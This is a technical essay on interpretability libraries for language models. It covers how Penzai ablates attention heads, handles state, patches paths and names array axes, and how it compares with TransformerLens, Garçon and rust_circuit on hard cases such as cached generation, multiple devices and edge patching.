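Penzai can't load GPT-2, so the earlier task of zeroing head 10.3 needs another model. Gemma 7B has 28 blocks with 16 heads each. This code zeroes its head 10.3:

```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class ScaleHeads(pz.nn.Layer):
    keep: pz.nx.NamedArray

    def __call__(self, z, **side):
        return z * self.keep.astype(z.dtype)

keep = pz.nx.wrap(jnp.ones(16).at[3].set(0), "heads")

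layer10 = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention).pick_nth_selected(10)
output = layer10.at(lambda a: a.attn_value_to_output)
ablated = output.at_instances_of(pz.nn.Linear).insert_before(ScaleHeads(keep))

logits = ablated(tokens)
```

The new layer sits just before the output matrix and multiplies z by 0 for head 3 and by 1 for the others. Penzai matches the two arrays by the name "heads", so the code doesn't depend on which dimension holds the heads.

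This is longer than the TransformerLens version, mainly because the researcher has to define a layer, but there is nothing to clean up afterward. The original `model` remains available alongside `ablated`, so an ablation can't affect later experiments unless the researcher uses the wrong variable. Because `keep` is an array in the pytree, the researcher can test another head in the same layer by changing only the array's values. If the researcher passes the edited model to a compiled function as an argument, JAX can reuse the compiled program for all 16 heads. Moving the layer to another block changes the structure, so JAX has to compile again.

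The toolshed has a layer for this task that doesn't use zeros. Penzai's *KnockOutAttentionHeads* goes after the softmax and redirects a head's attention to the beginning-of-text marker, where many heads attend when they have nothing else to do. With p for the head's pattern, p₀ for a pattern that puts all its weight on this marker, and m for a number between 0 and 1, it computes

```
p₀ + m (p − p₀)
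```

If p = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), then m = 1 leaves it unchanged and m = 0 gives (1, 0, 0). With m = 0.25, the result is (0.775, 0.05, 0.175), which still adds up to 1. This keeps the head's output closer to what later layers normally receive. According to the documentation, it may work less well for heads that never attend to the marker.

### Saving state in a model that can't change

Penzai's layers are immutable, but a layer that records activations must store them somewhere. Gemma also uses one matrix both to embed its input tokens and to compute its logits, so two parts of the model must share weights.

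Penzai's first design kept the whole model immutable and added a system of "data effects". This system automated a technique that the original version of Penzai's tutorial first demonstrates by hand. In the manual version, a function makes a temporary copy of the model with a mutable recorder in it, runs the copy, extracts the recorded value and discards the copy. JAX can compile the function because the mutable object never leaves it. With data effects, the researcher inserted a layer containing an immutable "request", and a handler wrapped around the model replaced each request with a reference to the handler. During a forward pass, the handler temporarily swapped in a mutable object, collected the results and returned them with the output.

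This was safe but cumbersome. Shared weights had to belong to an outer handler, so printing a layer showed only a reference to them. Anyone editing a model with shared weights had to detach the handlers first and reattach them afterward. Users also couldn't compile a single block on its own, because the block might refer to a handler outside it.

Version 0.2.0, which Google DeepMind released on 26 July 2024, replaced the system with two kinds of mutable variable. A `Parameter` holds weights, which only an optimizer changes. A `StateVariable` holds anything that a layer changes during a forward pass, like the slot in `Save`. The layers are still immutable, but they can contain these variables as leaves. Two layers share weights by containing the same `Parameter`.

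JAX can't handle the variables directly, so Penzai converts them before and after a transformation:

1. It takes the variables out of the model and leaves placeholders behind.
2. It "freezes" each variable, which produces an immutable snapshot of its value.
3. Inside the compiled function, it makes temporary mutable copies from the snapshots, puts them into the model and runs it.
4. It freezes the copies and returns them together with the output.

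Suppose a layer counts how often it has run, and the count is 4. The compiled function takes in 4 and returns 5, but the original variable stays at 4 until something writes the 5 back. `pz.variable_jit`, Penzai's replacement for `jax.jit`, passes in the old value, gets the new one from the compiled function and writes it back to the variable.

The new design is easier to use but less safe than the old one. An edited copy contains the same `Parameter` objects as the original, so training the original also changes the copy. Freezing the weights prevents this but also breaks the link between shared weights. For example, if a researcher freezes Gemma and then edits the embedding matrix, the matrix that computes the logits keeps its old values.

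### Edits that hooks express poorly

A hook can change a value as it passes through the model. Some experiments also require changing how a layer works or running several versions of a computation together.

**Fast generation.** A model generates text one token at a time. Without a cache, it processes the whole text again for each new token, so generating 100 tokens from a 1,000-token prompt means processing 104,950 tokens in total (1,000 for the first new token, up to 1,099 for the last). If each attention layer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, the model processes only 1,099. Penzai adds this cache by replacing every `Attention` with a `KVCachingAttention`. The new combinator keeps the old one's children, so a layer inserted after the softmax stays in place. Penzai's `KVCachingTransformerLM` converts a whole model and tracks token positions.

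Some interventions work differently after this change. After the prompt, each forward pass covers only one new token, so `Save` records only that token's row of the attention pattern, and a layer written to edit the fifth position no longer has access to it. `KnockOutAttentionHeads` should still work, because the beginning-of-text marker remains the first entry in the cache.

**Linear approximation.** Researchers sometimes want to know how much of an MLP layer's effect comes from its non-linearity. They can compare the layer f with its linear approximation around some input a:

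```
f(b) ≈ f(a) + f′(a) (b − a)
```

For f(x) = x², a = 3 and b = 3.5, the linear approximation f(a) + f′(a)(b − a) gives 9 + 6 × 0.5 = 12, while the true value is 12.25. Penzai's `LinearizeAndAdjust` is a combinator with three children: the original MLP and two others that compute a and b. It then calls `jax.jvp`, a JAX transformation that returns f(a) and f′(a)(b − a) together. This avoids computing the full matrix of derivatives, which for Gemma 7B's residual stream would have 3,072 × 3,072, or 9.4 million, entries per token. A PyTorch forward hook fires only after the layer has run, so the researcher would have to write separate code that calls the layer again.

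Path patching with hooks takes several runs of the model, but Penzai's tutorial does it in one. The tutorial adds a "worlds" dimension to the input, so the model processes several versions of the same text as a batch. A layer called `RewireComputationPaths` copies activations from one world to another.

To measure a head's direct effect on the output, without its effect through later layers, the tutorial uses two worlds, "indirect" and "direct", and ablates the head only in the direct one. At the start of every attention and MLP layer, the rewiring layer makes both worlds read the indirect world's residual stream. Each world still adds the attention or MLP output to its own stream.

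Take a residual stream with a single entry, which starts at 10. The head in block 1 adds 2, and block 2 adds a quarter of whatever it reads:

| | Indirect world | Direct world | Ordinary ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After block 1 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Block 2 reads | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| After block 2 | 15 | 13 | 12.5 |

The direct world ends up 2 lower than the indirect one, which is the head's direct effect. Ordinary ablation lowers the result by 2.5, so the remaining 0.5 reaches the output through block 2.

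Each additional world takes as much computation as another forward pass, but the method avoids the bookkeeping between runs. The printed model also shows every place where one world reads from another.

### Treescope

Since a Penzai model contains its own forward pass, a good way to print it is part of the design, and Johnson built Treescope for this. In a notebook, Treescope displays a model as an outline that the user can expand by clicking. It shows arrays as colored grids, with a summary of their values. Each part has a button that copies its path, for example `lambda root: root.sublayers[2]`, which the user can paste straight into a selector. In "roundtrip mode", Treescope prints Python code that rebuilds the model's structure, but not the numbers in its arrays.

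Printing the edited copy of the model shows whether the new layer is in the right place. Printing a PyTorch model doesn't confirm where a hook is attached, because attaching a hook doesn't add a module to the printout.

Treescope can also display arrays with more than two dimensions, as a grid of smaller grids. In the tutorial, the attention patterns have four dimensions: block, head, and the two token positions. Pointing at a cell shows all four coordinates, so a researcher who spots an unusual pattern can see which head produced it.

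Treescope is now a separate package. It also renders NumPy arrays, PyTorch models, and models from the JAX libraries Equinox and Flax NNX, so researchers can use it without converting anything to Penzai. For a PyTorch model, it shows only the modules, not the code that connects them.

### The Gemma 7B tutorial

Penzai's longest published example is a notebook that looks for induction heads in Gemma 7B. It needs an accelerator with at least 24 GB of memory, and the same analysis code works when the model is spread over several of Google's TPU chips. The notebook is intended as an exploration of the tools, not a rigorous measurement.

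The input is a sequence of 20 random digits followed by the same 20 digits. In the first half, the model gives the correct next digit a probability of 5–10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. In the second half, this rises to 80–100% after about four digits.

To find the induction heads, the tutorial saves the attention patterns of all 448 heads. With 20 repeated digits, an induction head should attend 19 tokens back, and about six of the ten highest-scoring heads do this clearly. Several of them also respond to digits that happen to recur within the first half, where copying doesn't help, which supports the view that they detect repetition in general.

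Ablating all ten heads badly damages the copying, and does the same with other digit sequences. It does less damage with repeated lists of random words, and makes very little difference to a list of countries and capitals, a repeated warning in ordinary English or the digits of π. The heads are therefore not responsible for every kind of repetition.

The tutorial then estimates the importance of each head from gradients with respect to m, the number that turns a head on or off. The gradients for these heads are tiny in the intact model but large when all ten heads are off, with the highest at 1.75 for head 21.2. Penzai describes this as the average gain in the correct token's log probability. However, the code sets 22 of the 40 predictions to zero and still divides by 40, so the average gain over the remaining 18 is about 3.9.

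The contrast arises because the heads can replace one another. Knocking out heads 20.13, 21.1, 21.2 and 21.5 together stops the copying, but restoring any one of them brings it back. A researcher who looked only at the gradients of the intact model would probably have dismissed all four. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the backup heads in GPT-2.

**Tracing their effect.** Next, the tutorial uses six worlds to restore the four heads' influence one route at a time. It measures the logit of the correct digit relative to the average of all ten digits:

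| Route restored | Change in relative logit |
|---|---|
| Directly to the output | +1.5 |
| Through the values of later attention heads | +1.1 |
| Through later attention patterns | −0.9 |
| Through the linear part of the MLP layers | +3.7 |
| Through the non-linear part of the MLP layers | −1.7 |

The changes add up to 3.7, so the direct route accounts for only about 40% of the total. Later layers amplify the heads' signal and partly suppress it. The individual figures depend on the order of the steps, though, so the MLP layers might have shown a different effect if the tutorial had restored them before the attention layers.

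Finally, the tutorial keeps the repeated sequence as input but patches the four heads with values from a different, non-repeating sequence. The model then confidently predicts digits from the first half of that other sequence. This is the strongest result in the notebook, because those digits could have reached the output only through the patched values.

In the reverse experiment, the tutorial runs the non-repeating sequence but gives the four heads the attention patterns they had on the repeated one. The model doesn't start copying, although a faint trace of copying is visible. (The plotted values are described as differences in log probability, but the code computes differences in probability.) Patching in the heads' value vectors as well doesn't help. The tutorial concludes that later MLP layers probably control whether the heads' output reaches the prediction. The experiment shows that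 the output of these four heads isn't enough to start the copying. It is weaker evidence for the role of the MLP layers, because other attention heads also behave differently on repeated text and could be what is missing.

Nearly all of this comes from one sequence of digits. The tutorial doesn't compare Penzai with other libraries on speed, memory or amount of code, so it shows that these experiments are possible in Penzai but not that they are easier there.

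### Models, releases and use

Penzai loads models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and GPT-NeoX families. The GPT-NeoX family includes Pythia, a set of models made for research. Google DeepMind's *Releases* records the addition of Gemma 2 in August 2024, less than two weeks after version 0.2.0. For Llama, Mistral and Pythia, the user loads the model with Hugging Face's library and then converts it. Penzai does not support GPT-2, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to build on earlier work, since Wang and colleagues' circuit and many later studies concern that model.

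Releases became less frequent after the first summer. Version 0.2.2 came out on 11 September 2024, and version 0.2.5, released on 8 April 2025, was still the latest in October 2025. Penzai's package description (2025) says it is "not an officially supported Google product", so users have no promise of maintenance or support for new models. Johnson's paper uses the Gemma tutorial as its example and mentions no research findings made with the library.

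## Penzai's named axes

Penzai could zero one of Gemma's heads regardless of where an array stores its heads, because it matched the arrays by the name "heads". Most software refers to an array's axes (its dimensions) by position, and the same position can mean different things in different arrays. EasyTransformer gives each kind of activation a fixed axis order, but `x[:, :, 5]` still selects neuron 5 from MLP activations, head 5 from the heads' z vectors and query position 5 from attention patterns. The expression runs in all three cases, so a researcher who has the wrong array in mind gets plausible numbers without a warning.

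### A softmax over the wrong axis

Take an array of attention scores for 2 heads, 3 query positions and 3 key positions, in that order. These are the scores of one head, with −∞ wherever the key comes after the query:

| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Query 1 | 0 | 1.10 | −∞ |
| Query 2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

To get the attention pattern, the softmax has to run over the keys, so that each query's weights add up to 1. In JAX this is `jax.nn.softmax(scores, axis=2)`. With `axis=1`, it runs over the queries instead:

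| | Over keys (correct) | Over queries (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Query 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 |
| Query 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 |
| Query 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25, 1 |

The model still runs, and the wrong result has the right shape. Its entries lie between 0 and 1, no query attends to a later token, and the middle row is correct. Only the row sums of 0.25, 1 and 1.75 show the mistake.

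This can happen without a typing error. Suppose the code works for one text, and a researcher later adds a batch axis at the front to process several texts at once. Axis 2 now holds the queries. Counting from the end with `axis=-1` avoids this problem, but breaks if someone adds an axis at the end.

A sum over the wrong axis is easier to notice when the axes differ in size, because the result has an unexpected length and a later operation will probably fail. But an ordinary forward pass has as many queries as keys, so the length doesn't reveal the mistake. Rush's essay *Tensor Considered Harmful* gives an example with images. A function that swaps axes 1 and 2 rotates a batch of images correctly. Given a single image of 96 × 96 pixels and 3 color channels, it swaps the width with the colors and returns a 96 × 3 × 96 array without raising an error.

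Standard mathematical notation can also leave it unclear which axis an operation applies to. *Named Tensor Notation* (Chiang, Rush and Barak, 2021) points out that the usual formula for attention doesn't specify whether the softmax runs over queries or keys, and that code based on the wrong reading "might still run without errors".

### tag, untag and nmap

Penzai's `NamedArray` wraps an ordinary JAX array. Each axis has either a position or a name, not both. Operations act on the positional axes and repeat over the named ones. Penzai's term for this style is "locally positional", because an axis has a position only while an operation needs one.

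The correct softmax takes four lines:

```python
scores  = pz.nx.wrap(array).tag("heads", "query", "key")
view    = scores.untag("key")
weights = pz.nx.nmap(jax.nn.softmax)(view)
pattern = weights.tag("key")
```

| Result of each line | Axes with positions | Axes with names |
|---|---|---|
| `scores` | none | heads: 2, query: 3, key: 3 |
| `view` | one, of length 3 | heads: 2, query: 3 |
| `weights` | one, of length 3 | heads: 2, query: 3 |
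| `pattern` | none | heads: 2, query: 3, key: 3 |

In the first line, `wrap` creates the `NamedArray` and `tag` names its axes. `untag` then removes the name "key" and gives that axis a position. `nmap` takes the ordinary softmax and returns a version that works on named arrays. The softmax receives only a vector of three scores, so it can't normalize over the wrong axis. The last line restores the name "key" to the output.

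Chiang and colleagues give the formal definition of this "lifting". Let f be a function that works on some of an array's axes, and let s be a choice of index for each of the other axes. The lifted function is then

```
f(X)[s] = f(X[s])        for every s
```

In the example, s is a combination such as "head 1, query 2". There are 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, so the softmax acts on six separate vectors. Penzai processes them all together with `jax.vmap` instead of looping over them in Python.

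With `jax.vmap` alone, a programmer has to state which axes to repeat over, whereas `nmap` infers them from the names. If the scores later gain a "batch" axis, lines two to four stay the same.

Forgetting `untag` can still cause a silent error. The tutorial from Penzai (2024) applies a sum to a 3 × 4 array whose axes both have names. Neither axis has a position, so the sum runs separately on each of the 12 numbers and returns it unchanged. The tutorial does this to show how `nmap` works, but someone who did it by accident in an experiment would get back the original array instead of a sum.

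### From queries and keys to scores

The scores come from dot products between queries and keys. Suppose each head's query and key vectors have four entries, on an axis called "embed":

```python
q = queries.untag("embed")
k = keys.untag("embed")
scores = pz.nx.nmap(jnp.dot)(q, k) / 2      # √4 = 2
```

| Array | Axes with positions | Axes with names |
|---|---|---|
| `queries` | none | query: 3, heads: 2, embed: 4 |
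| `keys` | none | key: 3, heads: 2, embed: 4 |
| `q` | one, of length 4 | query: 3, heads: 2 |
| `k` | one, of length 4 | key: 3, heads: 2 |
| `scores` | none | query: 3, heads: 2, key: 3 |

`jnp.dot` takes two vectors of four numbers and returns one number. Both arrays have a "heads" axis, so `nmap` pairs head 0 with head 0 and head 1 with head 1. The "query" and "key" axes each appear in only one array, so `nmap` combines every query with every key within each head. With two heads, three queries and three keys, this makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 dot products.

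The two position axes need different names. If both were called "seq", `nmap` would pair them up as it does with the heads and compute only six scores, each comparing a token's query with the same token's key.

Names also line up the mask that hides later tokens:

```python
later  = pz.nx.arange("query", 3) < pz.nx.arange("key", 3)
masked = pz.nx.nmap(jnp.where)(later, -1e9, scores)
```

The comparison produces a 3 × 3 array that is true wherever the key comes after the query, and the second line applies it to both heads. Code that identifies axes by position often has to insert axes of length 1 to make a mask fit. JAX, like NumPy, matches axes from the right, so adding a vector with one number per query to a 3 × 3 query-by-key array matches the vector to the keys without raising an error.

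Named axes don't prevent mistakes in the rest of a formula. The tutorial's attention example divides the scores by √10, where 10 is the number of tokens, but it should divide by √16 because the vectors have 16 entries. This makes the scores about 26% too large. Writing `queries.named_shape["embed"]` instead of a number would have looked up the correct size.

### Why Penzai has no named softmax

A library with named axes normally needs its own version of every array operation, and NumPy and JAX have hundreds of operations. Haliax, an earlier JAX library that partly inspired Penzai's system, has its own `dot`, `mean` and `argsort`, for example. These functions take axis names as arguments and are convenient to call, but each must be written separately.

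Penzai needs only `nmap` and a few helpers, because the operations themselves never see a name. Haliax has a special function for splitting one axis into two, for example. In Penzai, the user gives the axis a position and calls the ordinary `reshape`:

```python
x.untag("foo_and_bar").reshape((3, 4)).tag("foo", "bar")
```

Indexing and the methods of a `NamedArray`, such as `reshape` and `sum`, work this way without `nmap`. Penzai's *NamedArrayBase* shows how to look up token embeddings with `embedding_table.untag("vocab")[token_ids]`. `nmap` also accepts user-written functions, which is useful in research code.

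PyTorch's named tensors show how much work the other approach can take. PyTorch introduced them in 2019, with rules for each operation about which names had to match and which names the result received. PyTorch's *Named Tensors* (2019), last updated in June 2025, still describes them as a prototype. They didn't support indexing or PyTorch's neural network modules, and gradients had no names. In the forum thread *Status of named tensors*, a user reports an error from `permute`, which only reorders axes.

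PyTorch 2.13 removed the feature in July 2026, with instructions in the release notes for users to track axis order by position again. The removal was meant to cut "overhead and code bloat" (PyTorch, 2026). Penzai's design avoids much of this burden because users can call a new JAX function without anyone first writing naming rules for it.

### Other ways to name axes

PyTorch's named tensors kept their axes in a fixed order and used names partly as a check. Adding a vector with the axis "X" to one with the axis "Z" raised an error because their names differed at the same position. In Penzai, the same addition produces a grid with every combination of the two. This makes the attention mask so short, but it also lets a misspelled name go unnoticed. If the ablation layer for Gemma called its axis "head" instead of "heads", multiplying it by z would produce an array 16 times as large without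 raising an error.

**Named tensor notation**, by Chiang and colleagues, is for mathematics in papers, not for code. It writes the name of an axis under the operation, so readers can tell a softmax over "seq" from one over "heads". In a dot product, both arrays must use the same name for the shared axis. According to Penzai's *named_axes*, the main difference is that Penzai's users choose the axis separately for each array, so they can multiply an "embed" axis by an "input" axis without renaming either. This makes the check weaker, though. If a sequence happens to have as many tokens as the vectors have entries, Penzai will also accept a dot product between a query's "embed" axis and the keys' "key" axis.

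**einsum** describes a product in a short string. The query-key product above is `"qhe,khe->hqk"`, and einsum sums over e because it is missing from the output. The letters apply only to this call, and the arrays don't store them. Yang and Shan (2026) distinguish einsum from named tensors on this basis in *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation*.

A wrong letter can therefore turn one valid operation into another. Fervers, Bullinger and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Just Vectorization*, give the example of typing `"ij,ik->ik"` instead of `"ij,jk->ik"`, the string for matrix multiplication. With the matrices

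```
A = 1 2      B = 5 6      correct: 19 22      with the typo: 15 18
    3 4          7 8               43 50                     49 56
```

the typo multiplies each row of B by the sum of the same row of A. With named arrays, B would have no axis called "i", so asking for one would fail.

einops extends this kind of string to reshaping, repeating and operations such as maximum and mean, and allows whole words as axis names. Neither einsum nor einops has a softmax, so attention code that uses them still passes an axis position to the ordinary softmax, the step that went wrong in the first example. Fervers and colleagues propose their own library, einx, to extend the strings to any operation. In einx, the softmax over keys is `einx.softmax("b q [k] h", A)`, with brackets around the axis it acts on.

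Fervers and colleagues criticize named tensors because the code doesn't show an array's full shape. In Penzai, for example, the line `scores.untag("key")` doesn't show that the array also has head and query axes, while the einx string lists every axis. However, adding an axis requires changing the einx string but not the Penzai line.

### Costs

Penzai's users have to learn a new way to write familiar operations. Calling `jnp.sum` directly on a named array raises a type error, because most JAX functions accept only ordinary arrays. Instead of a single call, users write a chain of `untag`, `nmap` and often `tag`.

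Some JAX tools work on the array inside the `NamedArray` and bypass its names. After `untag`, an array is usually a `NamedArrayView`, whose positional axes can lie anywhere in the stored data. This avoids rearranging memory, but users can't safely stack such views with JAX's general pytree functions unless they first convert them with `with_positional_prefix`. In the tutorial, stacking unconverted views succeeds but produces an invalid array, and the error appears only when the code calls `check_valid`. Loops written with `jax.lax.scan` can also fail if two arrays have the same named axes in a different order, which `order_as` fixes.

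Axis order still matters when data enters or leaves Penzai. If an array from another library has its axes in the order heads, query, key and the user writes `tag("heads", "key", "query")`, every later step uses the wrong labels. Penzai can't detect this mistake when the query and key axes have the same length. To pass a result to a library without named axes, the user calls, for example, `pattern.unwrap("heads", "query", "key")`, and the order of the names determines the order of the axes.

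Penzai's axis names are plain strings, so "key", "keys" and "key_seq" are three unrelated axes. Haliax instead uses objects that combine a name with a size, such as `Axis("batch", 32)`, and can check an array against the size the programmer expected. Penzai's developers decided against this because layers store the names of the axes they act on. If these names included sizes, anyone who changed the size of an axis would have to update it throughout the model.

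### Evidence that names prevent errors

No published study appears to have measured whether named axes reduce programming errors. Johnson reports no such measurement for Penzai, and both Rush and Chiang et al. argue from examples. Their examples show that the errors are possible and easy to miss, but not how often they occur or how often named axes would prevent them.

When Yang and Shan wrote machine-checked proofs about einsum, they found named tensors easier to work with. A shape with i = 3 and k = 4 is the same whichever axis comes first, so they didn't have to keep track of reordered axes. Someone writing an interpretability experiment benefits from this too, but a proof assistant already rejects mistakes that Python would let through.

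To measure how widely researchers use the different schemes, Fervers and colleagues searched 11,898 code repositories linked from papers at machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2023 and 2025. About 35% used einsum and 21% used einops, compared with 0.02% for Haliax and none for Penzai. Four of the ten conferences took place in 2023, before Penzai existed, and Penzai's audience is also limited because it only works with JAX. Still, most researchers who want named axes evidently prefer to write the names in a string and keep their ordinary arrays.

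## The designs compared on hard cases

Suppose a researcher wants to halve the output of one attention head. In TransformerLens, the intervention is a function attached to a running model. In Garçon, it is a function that the notebook sends to a server along with the input. In Redwood's rust_circuit, it is a rewritten expression, and in Penzai, an edited copy of the model. In schematic form:

```
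TransformerLens    attach(model, hook), then model(x)
Garçon             forward(x, probes)
rust_circuit       evaluate(rewrite(expression), x)
Penzai             edit(model)(x)
```

In TransformerLens, `model(x)` can give different results depending on which hooks earlier code left on the model. In the other three libraries, the intervention is part of the request or object that the researcher runs.

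### Writing, inspecting, undoing and sharing

A hook or probe function is the quickest to write when the researcher only wants to change a value, because it takes a few lines of Python and the name of a place in the model. Penzai usually takes more code because a new operation needs its own layer class, but the same method can also change the model's structure. Redwood's expressions are most useful when a claim concerns the route between two components.

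Interventions are harder to inspect when there are two in the same place. If one hook sets an activation to 0 and another adds 1, the result is 1 if the addition runs last and 0 if it runs first. PyTorch runs hooks in the order the researcher attached them, but a printout of the model doesn't show the hooks. In Penzai, both operations are layers, so the printout shows them in order. Johnson objects that users of many other libraries must locate an activation before they can change it, and that each library has different conventions for this. Penzai's users also need to know which layer contains, for example, the softmax, but they can find it by expanding the printed model.

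Researchers sometimes need an intervention to stay in place across many experiments, for example when studying how GPT-2 compensates for an ablated head. TransformerLens has "permanent" hooks for this, Penzai's users keep the edited copy of the model, and Garçon's users pass the same probe with every call.

A researcher can share a TransformerLens experiment by publishing the hook function and the names of the hook point and the model, and a Penzai experiment by publishing the code that makes the edit. Garçon's probe functions were just as short, but nobody outside Anthropic could run them. The PyPI page for rust_circuit has no description, so someone who receives a script has to read other code to work out what its operations do.

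### Seven cases

In this table, "not documented" means that public sources don't describe how the library handles the case. It may still have been possible.

| Case | Garçon | TransformerLens | rust_circuit | Penzai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention left on by mistake | Probes last for one call | Possible with `add_hook` | Not documented | Original model stays unchanged |
| Generating many tokens | Not documented | Yes, with a cache | Not documented | Yes, with a cache |
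| Several devices | Yes, including several machines | Yes, with different layers on different GPUs | Not documented | Yes, through JAX |
| One edge between two heads | Not documented | Hooks on separate inputs for each head | Rewrite the expression | Parallel "worlds" and a custom layer |
| Approximate component | Probe overwrites the output | Hook overwrites the output | Rewrite the expression | Replace the layer |
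| Gradients | Yes | Yes | Not documented | Yes |
| Compilation | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Yes |
| New architecture | Add probe points to the model code | Write a weight conversion or, since 2026, an adapter | Not documented | Arrange layers and convert weights |

### A forgotten hook

TransformerLens' `add_hook`, unlike `run_with_hooks`, leaves hooks in place until the researcher resets the model. A `hooks` block is safer for several runs because the library removes the hooks when the block ends.

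The TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent about how to remove permanent hooks. *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the reference page for the 2026 wrapper, tells users to call `reset_hooks(including_permanent=True)`, but its entry for `reset_hooks` lists no such argument and describes the function as removing all hooks. If that entry is right, the recommended call fails with an error, and an ordinary reset may remove permanent hooks too.

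A Penzai user can make a similar mistake by running `ablated` instead of `model`. The results look just as plausible, but the wrong name is in the cell that produced them, whereas a forgotten hook may come from a cell that the researcher has since deleted.

### Generating text

When a model generates text, a cache of keys and values can change what an intervention does. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector at the last position in a middle layer, and the model continues a prompt of four tokens:

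| Forward pass | Edited positions with a cache | Edited positions without a cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5 and 6 | 6 |

With a cache, the later layers keep the keys and values they computed for position 4 in the first pass, which include the effect of the edit. Without one, the model computes position 4 again in the second pass, when it is no longer the last position, so the hook no longer edits it. Turning off the cache should affect only speed, but here it changes the experiment. With a cache, removing the hook halfway through also leaves its earlier effects in place. The same happens in Penzai. Adding a steering vector at every position avoids the problem in both libraries.

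An edit at a fixed position can also fail during cached generation, since each pass after the prompt contains only one token. On such a pass, `z[:, 5] = 0` raises an error in PyTorch, but `z[:, 5:6] = 0` silently does nothing because the slice is empty.

The 2026 wrapper's `generate` function can return activations as well as text. It gets them by running the finished text through the model once more. In the steering example, this extra pass would edit at most the final position, so the returned activations would not be the ones that produced the text.

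The generation function also ignores the option to put a beginning-of-text marker before the prompt, while an ordinary forward pass on a string adds one by default. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add the marker itself, so the token at position 5 in an ordinary run is at position 4 during generation. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by tokenizing the text once and passing the same tokens to both functions.

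Elhage and colleagues don't describe a generation function for Garçon. A user could call `forward` in a loop and append one token each time, but this would be slow without a cache.

### Several devices

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documents a setting, `n_devices`, that divides a model's layers among several GPUs. With 80 layers and four GPUs, each GPU holds 20. The layers run one after another, so only one GPU works at a time on a single text, and the setting makes room for a larger model without making it faster. A hook must also put its own data, such as a vector it adds to an activation, on the same GPU as that activation, or PyTorch raises an error.

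JAX can also split a single layer across devices, for example by having four devices each compute four of Gemma 7B's 16 heads at the same time. Penzai's edits then run on all four devices without separate code for each. Garçon was built for models on several machines, but Elhage and his co-authors don't explain what a probe function receives when several GPUs each hold part of one activation.

Loading a model can take more memory than running it. *TDHook* (2025), a paper on a competing library, reports that TransformerLens needs extra memory to convert a model to its unified format, and that this scales poorly with model size. At the old class's default precision of four bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 28 GB, or 56 GB if the original and converted weights are in memory together.

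### One edge between two heads

In a computational graph, an edge carries the output of one component to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of an edge from component i to component j as

```
effect = M(normal run) − M(run with a replaced value on edge i → j)
```

M is the number of interest, such as a logit difference. Everything else that reads component i must still receive its normal output.

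*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* uses a two-layer network as its example:

```
A(x) = f0(x) + x
G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x)
```

Let f0(x) = 2x and f1(a) = a², with A = x + f0(x) and an output of f1(A) + A. For x = 1, A is 3 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. For x = 2, f0 gives 4 instead of 2. If that 4 replaces f0's output everywhere in the first run, A rises to 5 and the output to 25 + 5 = 30. If it replaces f0's output only on the edge to f1, the output is 25 + 3 = 28. The edge-only replacement is easy in a library built on expressions, which can hold the two uses of f0 as separate terms.

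TransformerLens can do it with two optional settings. One computes every head's output separately, and the other gives each head its own copies of the residual stream for its queries, keys and values. A hook on the receiving head's copy subtracts the sender's normal output and adds the replacement, here 3 − 2 + 4 = 5, so no other component receives the change directly.

The settings are off by default, partly to save memory. For GPT-2 small and a text of 1,024 tokens, the separate inputs in each layer contain 3 × 12 × 1,024 × 768 values, which take up 113 MB. Saving them for all 12 layers takes about 1.4 GB, in addition to the 1.9 GB for the ordinary activations.

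In Penzai, the researcher can run the normal and altered inputs as two worlds and insert a layer that takes one head's query from the other world. Limiting the change to a single edge requires a custom layer, because the query matrix normally processes the same input for all heads. A Garçon user would need a probe point at each head's input, which Anthropic could add to its model code.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for important edges. ACDC works backward from the output, patching one edge at a time and removing those with little effect. The circuit for indirect object identification has 1,041 edges by the paper's count, and the full model has more than ten times as many, so testing every edge once would take over 10,000 forward passes.

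Redwood supported this work through REMIX, but TransformerLens lists it among research involving its library. Hooks are therefore good enough for experiments on thousands of edges, once someone has written software to manage them.

Such searches can save time by skipping layers that a patch can't affect. The older TransformerLens class can start a forward pass at any layer from a saved residual stream. Testing one patch at the start of each of 12 layers then takes 78 layer runs instead of 144. The 2026 wrapper can't start partway through, because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over the layers.

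### Approximate components

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic study, replaced a model's MLP layers with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. A hook can do this by overwriting an MLP's output, but the original MLP still runs first. A PyTorch user can avoid running it by assigning a new module in its place, but the model stays changed until the user puts the old module back. Penzai replaces the layer in a copy of the model and leaves the original unchanged.

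The component in that study is harder to insert than a single layer because it reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of several later layers. None of the libraries can insert it through a one-for-one replacement. Hooks could store the intermediate results in a Python dictionary, and Penzai's layers could share them through a state variable.

In Garçon, the approximation's weights also have to reach the server. If the function contains them, cloudpickle sends them with every call. For a large approximation, it would be better to load the weights from storage once and keep them on the server.

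### Gradients and compilation

A researcher may want to know how the model's output changes with the strength m of an intervention, for example when a hook multiplies a head's output by m. In TransformerLens, m can be an ordinary PyTorch variable, and PyTorch computes its gradient. The hook should return a new array, because overwriting values in place can cause an error if PyTorch needs the old values for the backward pass.

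Garçon can compute gradients too, but the server receives its own copy of m along with the function. The gradient would be on the server, so the researcher would have to save and fetch it. In Penzai, the researcher freezes the model's variables and differentiates with `jax.grad`, which returns the gradient as an ordinary result.

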